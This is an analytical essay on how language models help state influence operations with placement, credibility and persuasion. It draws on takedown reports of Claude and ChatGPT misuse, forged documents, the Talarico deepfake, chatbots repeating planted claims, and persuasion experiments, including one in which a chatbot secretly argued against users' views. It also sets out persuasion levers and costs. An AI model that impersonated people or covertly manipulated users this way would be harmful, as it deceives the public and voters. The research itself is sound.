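Radio Lengo Songo, the Wagner Group's station in the Central African Republic, did get others to repeat its material. In the operation that Anthropic disrupted, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into copy that read like a local journalist's work. The station broadcast the material daily on 98.9 FM. Telegram channels and local news outlets then repeated it, which is how the operation reached Category Four.

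Four other accounts belonged to people producing copy for Russian state media. One belonged to the former editor of Sputnik Moldova, whose articles went to that outlet's Telegram channel and to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that posed as a local commentator. An employee of another state broadcaster used Claude for on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts.

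Access to an established outlet did not guarantee a large audience, since the Telegram post that Anthropic matched had only about 2,000 views. Anthropic could not tell how much of any outlet's output had passed through Claude, so it can't say how much the model added to the outlets' reach.

These newsrooms nevertheless suggest that a model may help a sponsor that already owns a broadcaster more than one starting with nothing, even though the newcomer needs more help. A station with airtime to fill can broadcast whatever extra material the model produces. It already has a way to reach an audience, so labour or language skill may well be what limits it. Anthropic found that each employee could produce far more with Claude than alone.

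### Can a model get past an editor?

The best objection to treating placement as untouched by AI is that every outlet has a price of entry, and models lower it. An operator who wants to publish in a foreign newspaper has to write an article, find the right editor, send a persuasive pitch and answer any questions. If all this costs *c* hours of work for each attempt, and editors accept a share *a* of the attempts, then the average cost of one published article is

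*c*/*a*.

Suppose that an attempt takes eight hours by hand and editors accept one in 20. Each published article then takes an average of 160 hours of work. If a model cuts each attempt to one hour, the average falls to 20 hours, even though editors are no easier to convince. They may well become harder to convince as machine-written pitches fill their inboxes, but in this example the acceptance rate would have to fall to one in 160 before the operator was again spending 160 hours per article.

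Language models might also help operators get a larger share of their submissions accepted. Linvill told NPR that AI gave the Iranian operators language that "looked and felt and read authentic", to the point that legitimate outlets published it. He said an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. If he is right, poor English was part of what kept Iranian writers out of these outlets, and AI made placement easier by improving their English.

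The history of Peace Data makes Linvill's judgement plausible. Its operators paid real freelancers to write for an invented outlet, whereas those behind Bogus Bylines invented the freelancers and sent their work to real outlets. Each article then has to be written well enough to pass an editor, which a foreign team can now manage without hiring a native speaker. Pathé's Soviet handlers needed a real Frenchman, while the Iranian operators used seven invented authors, although none of them had Pathé's connections.

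Models also help operators reach someone else's audience without going through an editor. In the operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy the activist's style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise what was happening. Impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. That is a tiny audience, but the contacts already trusted the person they believed was writing. Operators may also be able to bypass editors by planting claims online that chatbots then repeat.

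Little is known about how often these attempts succeed. Press coverage of Bogus Bylines gives the number of published articles but not the number of pitches. An acceptance rate of one in ten would mean about 1,000 pitches over the 15 months, while one in a hundred would mean 10,000, or about 22 a day. A small team with an AI model could manage either, so we can't tell from the number of articles alone whether editors were easy to fool or the operators were just persistent. Syndication further complicates the count, because one editor's approval can lead to several published copies.

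The field experiment on state legislators that Goldstein and colleagues described had a known number of attempts, but no comparable figure exists for newspapers. The experiment also measured replies to emails, and a legislator who replies to a constituent risks much less than an editor who prints a stranger's article.

The number of outlets would limit placement even if the acceptance rate were good. The Iranian operators got into about a dozen, mostly small or medium-sized ones that specialised in international affairs. If pitches took less work, the operators could approach all the others, but the most trusted newspapers tend to have the most staff to check who a contributor is. An operator can replace seven exposed names in an afternoon, but getting a new one into Middle East Monitor will take longer if its editors now ask new writers for a video call.

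## Credibility: being taken for a trustworthy source

An influence operation may need a credible source, credible evidence, or both. An editor might check a new contributor's identity by asking for a video call, and check the article's content by sending it to a specialist. If Varnia's service persuades a retired Tolmarkian admiral to speak against the air base, many people will trust the admiral as a source and won't need to see any documents. An anonymous account can post the forged defence-ministry memo, because readers who accept the memo as evidence don't need to trust whoever posted it.

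A language model could write both the admiral's speech and the memo. How much that helps Varnia depends on how much of their credibility comes from the writing.

### How Soviet fronts gained standing and lost it

The Soviet Union used front organisations to acquire credible sources. The best known, the World Peace Council, grew out of a congress that met in Paris and Prague in 1949. Its first president, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist, but he had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and headed France's atomic energy commission. A warning about nuclear weapons was more credible from him than from a Soviet diplomat. Pablo Picasso supplied the dove for the congress's poster. In 1950 the movement launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons, and claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. Many came from communist countries, where refusing to sign was risky, but millions of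 people in France and Italy signed too.

The World Peace Council drew its standing from the reputations of Joliot-Curie and Picasso and from a sincere fear of nuclear war, so Moscow did not have to invent it. The council ran into trouble when Soviet policy conflicted with the cause of peace, because Moscow still expected it to take the Soviet side. It campaigned against American wars and missiles but defended the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. When huge crowds marched against new missiles in Western Europe a few years later, independent groups such as European Nuclear Disarmament opposed both Soviet and American missiles and kept their distance from the council. In 1989 the council admitted that about 90% of its money came from the Soviet Union.

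Western governments had spent decades publicising the council's Soviet connection, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from exposure and how much from the council's own positions. Better writing would not have fixed either problem. A sponsor can make a front look independent by letting it disagree, but then the sponsor gives up some of the control it is paying for. A language model can make a front cheaper to staff, but the sponsor must still choose between control and the appearance of independence.

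### Experts who had never heard of their institute

The International Burke Institute, the Russian-promoted think tank with the copied articles, listed distinguished people as members without asking them. According to OpenAI, its website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that the list also included two scholars who had died before the institute existed. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, writes that it included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. The site also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

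The site borrowed authority for its copied articles in much the same way. It took a paper on migration from the Migration Policy Institute and put the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science on it.

OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the site, and not for these articles or the institute's reports on individual countries. They sought out real scholars' names and work even though ChatGPT could have produced a plausible paper on migration in minutes. Perhaps copying was quicker still, or perhaps they thought real research would stand up better if a specialist read it.

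Anyone who phoned a listed expert could discover the deception. Joliot-Curie, by contrast, had agreed to lead the World Peace Council, and the researchers "Dark Clark" hired had written their own articles. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that after OpenAI published its findings, the Burke site reassigned the migration paper to one of its real authors. That author was still not a member of the institute. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. A handful of real people in Israel may also have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

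Few people saw most of the posts, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Brandt thinks the infrastructure matters more than the reach. According to Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, the operators tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real research-hosting sites. Brandt also credits AI with removing the language mistakes that gave earlier campaigns away, but that is harder to accept for this operation, which still made some obvious ones.

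### Speaking through real people

The operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates tried to have real witnesses deliver its messages. It had Claude write testimony for two named people to give at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. It also took over the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, so that material serving one side in Sudan's war would seem to come from independent local people. A second front organisation copied a real Swiss one and published human rights reports that the state had written.

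Anthropic says in its list of trends that speakers delivered ghost-written testimony in a live session of the council, but it says in its account of the case that it can't confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. Both could be true if the speakers read out the text and no diplomat paid attention, though Anthropic doesn't say that this happened.

Claude saved the operator some drafting, but a speech of that kind runs to a page or two, and a competent official could write it in an afternoon. The operator still needed two people with a plausible claim to speak for Sudanese civilians and an organisation that could get them into the room.

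The writing mattered much more in the operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement rather than a state. Its operators told Claude, in Persian, that it was now an activist whose Telegram posts it had read. The activist's contacts could then judge who was writing only from the text. They would have known his vocabulary, jokes and opinions, but the model could copy all three from thousands of his posts. Before language models, the operators would have needed a writer who had studied the man closely and could reply immediately at any hour. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

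In this case, a model provided credibility that would otherwise have required a rare human skill. This worked because the contacts already trusted the activist and talked to him in writing. A phone call would have been harder to fake, although voice cloning makes that easier too. A state security service could use the same method against its dissidents.

Borrowing an institution's name takes less work. The Iranian state-aligned operators in Anthropic's report attributed false claims to RAND and Brookings, two American research institutions. *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, reports that Russia's use of trusted media brands against the West grew 850% in a year. This is good evidence that imitating a news outlet has become easy, but not that more readers fall for the imitations. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final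 stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that Russian operators used the tactic again before the November 2026 American midterm elections, along with AI-manipulated videos of celebrities.

### Forged documents and stolen ones

A document can be credible without a trusted person behind it if it survives inspection, but Cold War forgeries often didn't. Before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, African and Asian Olympic committees received letters containing racist threats, signed in the name of the Ku Klux Klan. American officials examined the letters and their language and attributed them to the KGB. A forger has to get every detail right, because an expert can check the typeface, letterhead, job titles and reference numbers, and whether the supposed author was in the office that day.

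If a document has *n* details that an expert can check, and the forger gets each one right with probability *p*, the chance that the document contains no mistake is

*p*^*n*.

If a forger gets each detail right 95% of the time, a document with 20 details has a 36% chance of containing no errors. At 99% accuracy, the chance rises to 82%, so better tools help a great deal with a single forged letter. A model that can spell "Lind" would have prevented Secondary Infektion's misspelling of the name.

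A state that leaks stolen documents doesn't need readers to trust it as a source. In July 2016, three days before the Democratic Party's convention, WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. Some showed committee staff, who were supposed to be neutral, disparaging Bernie Sanders, Hillary Clinton's rival for the nomination. The committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation within two days. In October, WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign.

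The resignation authenticated the first set more convincingly than an expert could have. Readers could test the second set themselves, because many of Podesta's emails carried a digital signature that mail servers add automatically. The sender's server computes a short code from the message and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a public key that the sender's domain publishes. If someone changes a word of the signed text, the check fails. When Donna Brazile, the committee's interim chair, suggested that someone had doctored the emails, security researchers checked the signature on one of the disputed messages and found it valid.

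The leaks may not have succeeded only because they were real. WikiLeaks already had an audience, the timing was excellent, and reporters had a bitter contest to cover. In May 2017, hackers released a large cache of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign less than two days before the French presidential vote. Much of it was genuine, but Macron's staff warned that it contained fakes. The legal ban on last-minute campaigning was about to begin, French media mostly held back, and Macron won easily.

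Secondary Infektion is a closer comparison because the same operation released both forged and apparently genuine material. Its forged letters from ministers gained little attention, while its British trade papers, which appear to be real, reached the national press. This was partly because somebody had also emailed the papers to the Labour Party. Their authenticity probably mattered most afterward, when a politician had to decide whether it was safe to use them publicly.

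### Would better fakes have closed the gap?

Better fakes would have closed some of that gap for a single document, but a whole archive is harder to forge. If each of 20,000 invented emails contained five checkable details, there would be 100,000 details to get right. Even a forger who got only one in 100,000 wrong on average would have just a 37% chance of producing an archive with no errors. Nobody checks every detail, but thousands of reporters, party workers and partisans searched the real emails, and each of them knew different things. The size of the leak made the genuine emails more believable, but it would also have made forged ones easier to catch.

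A model also can't produce a valid cryptographic signature without the secret key, however good its prose. And the supposed recipient of a forged email can expose it. If Varnia invents a message from Tolmark's defence minister to the minister's deputy, both of them know that it is false, and the deputy can open the mailbox to prove it.

A forger can partly overcome this by starting from real material. In autumn 2016, hackers stole the emails of David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia. A pro-Russian group then published an altered version of one stolen document, which made independent Russian journalists appear to be in foreign pay. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator whom Anthropic banned forged gendarmerie and defence-ministry documents from original design files. The correct letterhead came from those files, not from Claude.

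Many successful forgeries were never examined by an expert, or were examined too late, and some people believed even the clumsy embassy memo in Nigeria. A fake released just before an election may only need to be believed for a few days.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former pupil accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual assault. The accusation was false. The real former student denied it and said the videos were fake, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). More than 850,000 people saw the video on its first day, according to Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), before X suspended the account that had posted it.

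Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian group that spreads invented stories through influencers. The group had already made a very similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. The method did not always need advanced tools. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist quoted in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video, but he called a companion video about Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, a "fairly low-tech fake". The Brown video imitated a newscast and used photographs of his real former staff.

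Both videos used real people's names, which made the claims look checkable but also let those people deny them. One of Brown's former interns told reporters that the claims in her name were "completely made up".

The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico faced such an accusation. Microsoft's Copilot and two Google products, the Gemini chatbot and the AI Overview that appears above search results, repeated the invented story. None of the pages the AI Overview cited discussed it. A voter who distrusts an anonymous account on X may well trust an answer from Google. The Council on Foreign Relations essay argues that AI has therefore become a way to distribute such stories as well as produce them.

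The essay attributes the error to a *data void*, a subject on which reliable information doesn't yet exist. For the first few hours after someone invents an accusation, the only pages that mention it are the ones spreading it. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots, and it may simply have benefited from them.

NewsGuard's test shows that the tools could mislead a voter who asked, but not how many voters asked. Google and Microsoft could count them, but neither replied to NewsGuard's questions. Copies of the videos were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, a small number compared with the first day's audience. The result of the race can't show what the video changed either, because it doesn't separate voters who saw the video from those who didn't.

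### Did Russia feed the chatbots?

The Pravda network is a large group of Kremlin-linked websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant for machines rather than people. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They said Russia was flooding the web so that chatbots would absorb its stories, either in training or when searching for an answer, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

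Chatbots may instead cite such sites when data voids leave them nothing better to find. Grooming models would let Russia give almost any claim the authority of a chatbot's answer. Data voids would let it do this only on topics with little reliable reporting, and more reporting would fix the problem.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) compared the two explanations. In April 2025 its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each to allow for chance. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. All 34 answers with Pravda citations were to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none were to the three questions about claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Successful grooming should have produced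 citations across all kinds of questions. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

This is good evidence that flooding the web does not override well-known facts. It is weaker evidence about what Russia intends, because an operator can create a data void by inventing an event that nobody else has reason to report. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses news sites for disinformation risk, tested LLMs on such claims in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). For example, GDI asked the French company Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

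Both models in the GDI study repeated false or contested claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral's model did so in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. When GDI tried hiding 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost vanished from its results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims did not fall. The sample of 34 was too small to be conclusive.

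A larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), points to a third explanation. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void can't explain them. The share didn't rise before the vote, though a campaign aimed at the election might be expected to raise it. The researchers attribute the difference between languages mainly to how assistants choose sources in each one. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified state-owned sources as such.

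A front that would not convince a specialist can also pass as a credible source in a chatbot's answers. *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises a study by the British think tank Demos of 3,000 chatbot answers. The questions were about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the foundation's claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from. A chatbot that searches the web doesn't contact the experts a site lists, so a respectable-looking site may be enough.

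The headline figures differ so much partly because the studies asked different questions:

| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda claims, most of them obscure | 5% |
| GDI | False or contested claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, often with a caveat |
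| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims by a sanctioned Russian front | About 17% |

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe the largest test. They automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives even when the question came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news. The test is the best guide to what a typical user asking about Ukraine will see, but it is less informative about the first day of an invented scandal, because somebody has usually rebutted propaganda by the time researchers collect it.

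How much chatbots help Russia depends partly on what people would use instead. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots were better at avoiding the false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. People may therefore become harder to deceive if they switch from a search engine to a chatbot, but easier to deceive if they keep using the search engine and now read its AI summaries.

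### When people doubt everything

Cheap fakes also change how people treat genuine evidence. Suppose that *g* genuine recordings of politicians' misdeeds and *f* convincing fakes appear each year, and that viewers can't tell them apart. A sensible viewer should then believe any one recording with probability

*g*/(*g* + *f*).

If viewers can't tell fake recordings from genuine ones, their confidence in any one recording should match the share that are genuine. With nine genuine recordings and one fake, that share is 90%. If AI raises the number of fakes to 81, it falls to 10%. Viewers then believe each fake a ninth as much as before, which is bad for a forger with one good video. Forgers as a group still gain, because 81 fakes at 10% attract more belief in total than one at 90%. A politician caught on a genuine recording also gains, because a viewer who would have been 90% sure it was real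 is now only 10% sure.

Legal scholars call this last effect the "liar's dividend", and it doesn't depend on AI. In April 2022, after reporters photographed dead civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, Russia's defence ministry called the images staged. Satellite pictures showed bodies lying in the same street while Russian troops still held the town. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the effect in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but the tactic largely failed against video. The experiments predate convincing AI video, so the tactic may now work better against video than it did then.

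The calculation depends on how many fakes viewers think there are, and warnings can raise that number even if no one makes new ones. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites research showing that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media and make people more sceptical of accurate reports. This can benefit a state that wants its rivals' citizens to trust nothing, even if they recognise every video it makes as fake, but it hurts a state that wants them to believe one particular story.

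Widespread doubt does the least harm to evidence that people can check themselves, such as an email with a valid signature. If recordings and scanned letters lose their value, signed emails become more valuable by comparison, and Varnia would gain more by hacking the defence ministry's mail server than by forging better memos.

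## Persuasion: changing minds once the message arrives

Suppose the harbour newspaper prints Varnia's forged memo and its readers take it for genuine. The number of minds the memo changes is the number of people who read it multiplied by the share of those readers who change their view because of it. A memo that moves 2% of 1,000 readers changes 20 minds, and so does one that moves 0.2% of 10,000.

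Most experiments on AI and persuasion measure only the second number. The best studies of a real operation looked at both.

### Who saw the Internet Research Agency's posts

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) followed 1,496 Americans through the 2016 presidential campaign. YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts the respondents followed and searched for those that Twitter later traced to foreign influence operations.

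About 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the election, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's timeline contained no posts from the agency. The average respondent's contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

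The posts also went largely to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary users they followed, and few people had chosen to follow a Russian account themselves.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views before the campaign with the same person's views just before the vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion, in perceived polarisation or in voting. A study can also find nothing because it is too small, so they calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

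Their best estimate for the vote itself was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, with a range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. The agency's tweets probably did not decide Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, unless the tweets were far more common there than elsewhere. The range applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If each switch took a vote from Hillary Clinton, a 0.78-point gain would change the margin by 1.56 points among Twitter users, but by only about 0.3 points across a state with the national share of them.

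Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They surveyed them in October and November 2017, while the agency was still active, and used Twitter's own data to identify who had interacted with its accounts. Those who had interacted showed no noticeable change in any of six outcomes, including dislike of the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts they followed.

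This result is much weaker than it sounds, because only 44 people in the main comparison first interacted with the agency between the two surveys. A simple comparison of those 44 with the 1,106 people in the control group has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Bail and colleagues also ran an analysis over a longer period, with 213 people who had interacted with the agency between early 2016 and April 2018. The larger group cuts the margin to about 0.15, and they again found no effect, but this analysis covered only how liberal or conservative people said they were.

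The two studies are good evidence that a large volume of trolling persuaded few Twitter users, though neither was an experiment and neither covered Facebook, Instagram or the stolen emails. They also show why multiplying reach by an average effect can mislead, since the people who were easiest to reach were probably among the hardest to persuade. In Bail's sample, the people most likely to interact with the agency were heavy users with a strong interest in politics and one-sided networks.

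### From propaganda articles to conversations

Early experiments tested whether a model could write as persuasively as a propagandist. In a study of 8,221 Americans, *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Josh Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) compared real articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same themes. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. An English speaker could make GPT-3's articles as persuasive as the originals by improving the prompts or picking out the best articles.

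GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. They suggest that a model could replace a propaganda writer years ago with little loss of persuasive power, but not that it made the propaganda much better.

A propagandist could never hold a separate conversation with every reader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

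Larger models persuaded better, but only by about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in computing power. Later training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would persuade someone, and used it to choose among a dozen or more candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

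An operator could run that small model without any company monitoring its use. But the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which the researchers had measured how much each person's views changed. Few intelligence services have such data, and one that wanted it would first have to recruit participants.

People seem harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained after a month. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points. Most Americans had probably heard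 much more about Trump than about psychedelics, which may explain the difference. Nature Asia also points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. An influence operation would normally conceal that intent.

### Newer models against professionals

In 2025, several experiments still found that models were about as persuasive as people, but that has changed. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Talking to a model raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds while the typical chat ran to seven turns. But the extra time is part of the advantage of a conversation, if people are willing to talk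 that long.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against stronger opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more if they did well, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models also beat professional fundraisers, including in how much money people gave. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7.

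The advantage seems to come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the models lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching.

This is an important limit for influence operations, because a persona who claims to be a Tolmarkian fisherman can't send 294 well-sourced words in under a second without revealing that it's a machine. It has to write like a person, so it loses the AI's advantage over human persuaders. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, at any hour and in thousands of conversations at once, which no troll farm could have hired people to do.

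Between five and ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. An operation aimed at next week's vote can ignore this, but one trying to turn a country against an alliance would have to keep its audience in conversation for years.

### Persuasion and accuracy

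The most persuasive settings in the 2025 experiments also produced the most inaccurate claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

In the same study, a model told to use fabricated information made slightly more false claims but did not persuade people any better. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly than a cause of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants were almost unable to tell when their partner was making things up. An operator therefore gains little from inventing facts if a model can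 supply enough real ones that support the same conclusion, but it also loses almost nothing when the model makes mistakes.

Nobody has settled why facts persuade people, or whether they always do. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same kind of instruction to use information and found no overall advantage. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11.

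A changed opinion may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But it found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. If Varnia wants signatures or a crowd at the harbour gates, an opinion survey is a poor guide to which messages will work.

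### Why paid participants remove the placement problem

Participants in the 2026 debating experiments typically chatted for 14 minutes, but they earned about £12 an hour, so the results can't show whether anyone would have listened unpaid. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* acknowledges this and suggests that getting people's attention may be the main bottleneck.

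A field experiment from November 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. Participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the researchers had secretly told it to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. These participants' views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation about basic income, of the kind most experiments use, shifted others' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

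If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves about 14% of people from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.034 moves about 1.4%. Even the smaller shift would be enough to swing a close referendum, but only if the whole electorate used the altered chatbot. A company that runs a popular chatbot has that kind of audience. To reach one, Varnia would have to break into the company, control it or build a rival that people liked.

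The secret version probably did badly because it had to wait for a suitable moment, and basic income doesn't come up often. A subject that people raise every day might give it more chances, but people would also be more likely to notice it.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In surveys of 10,417 people, they found that conversations with Claude were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On the tuition question, about 5 percentage points of the effect remained about a month later, or one lasting supporter for every 20 conversations.

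To find people willing to talk, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added 5 cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68. Winning one voter's lasting support took 20 conversations, or about $74.

The model accounts for only $1 of the $74 cost of persuading each voter, and the rest went to getting people to listen. Offering people a $1 reward brought the total down to $53, and hiring them through the survey site Prolific brought it to $48.

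Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. That estimate depends on how much of an advertisement's effect survives outside a survey, where people talk over advertisements or look at their phones. An advertisement cost about 5 cents a view. If it kept its full 5-point effect, it would persuade one viewer in 20 and cost $1 per persuaded voter. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, which raises the cost to $100. For the chatbot, they assumed that all of the effect would survive.

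| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot, with unpaid users from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison assumes that an advertisement keeps 1% of its effect and a chatbot keeps 100%. If the advertisement instead keeps as much as the experts' median estimate, it costs $7, about a tenth as much as the chatbot. The chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 1.4% of their effect.

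Some difference in treatment is fair, because a person who chooses to chat is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But the researchers noticed that people who came from Meta engaged less than paid participants, so the chatbot's effect should be discounted somewhat too. Newer models improve the comparison for the chatbot, but if a conversation now persuades twice as many people, its cost falls from $74 to $37, still about five times the cost of the advertisement at 14%.

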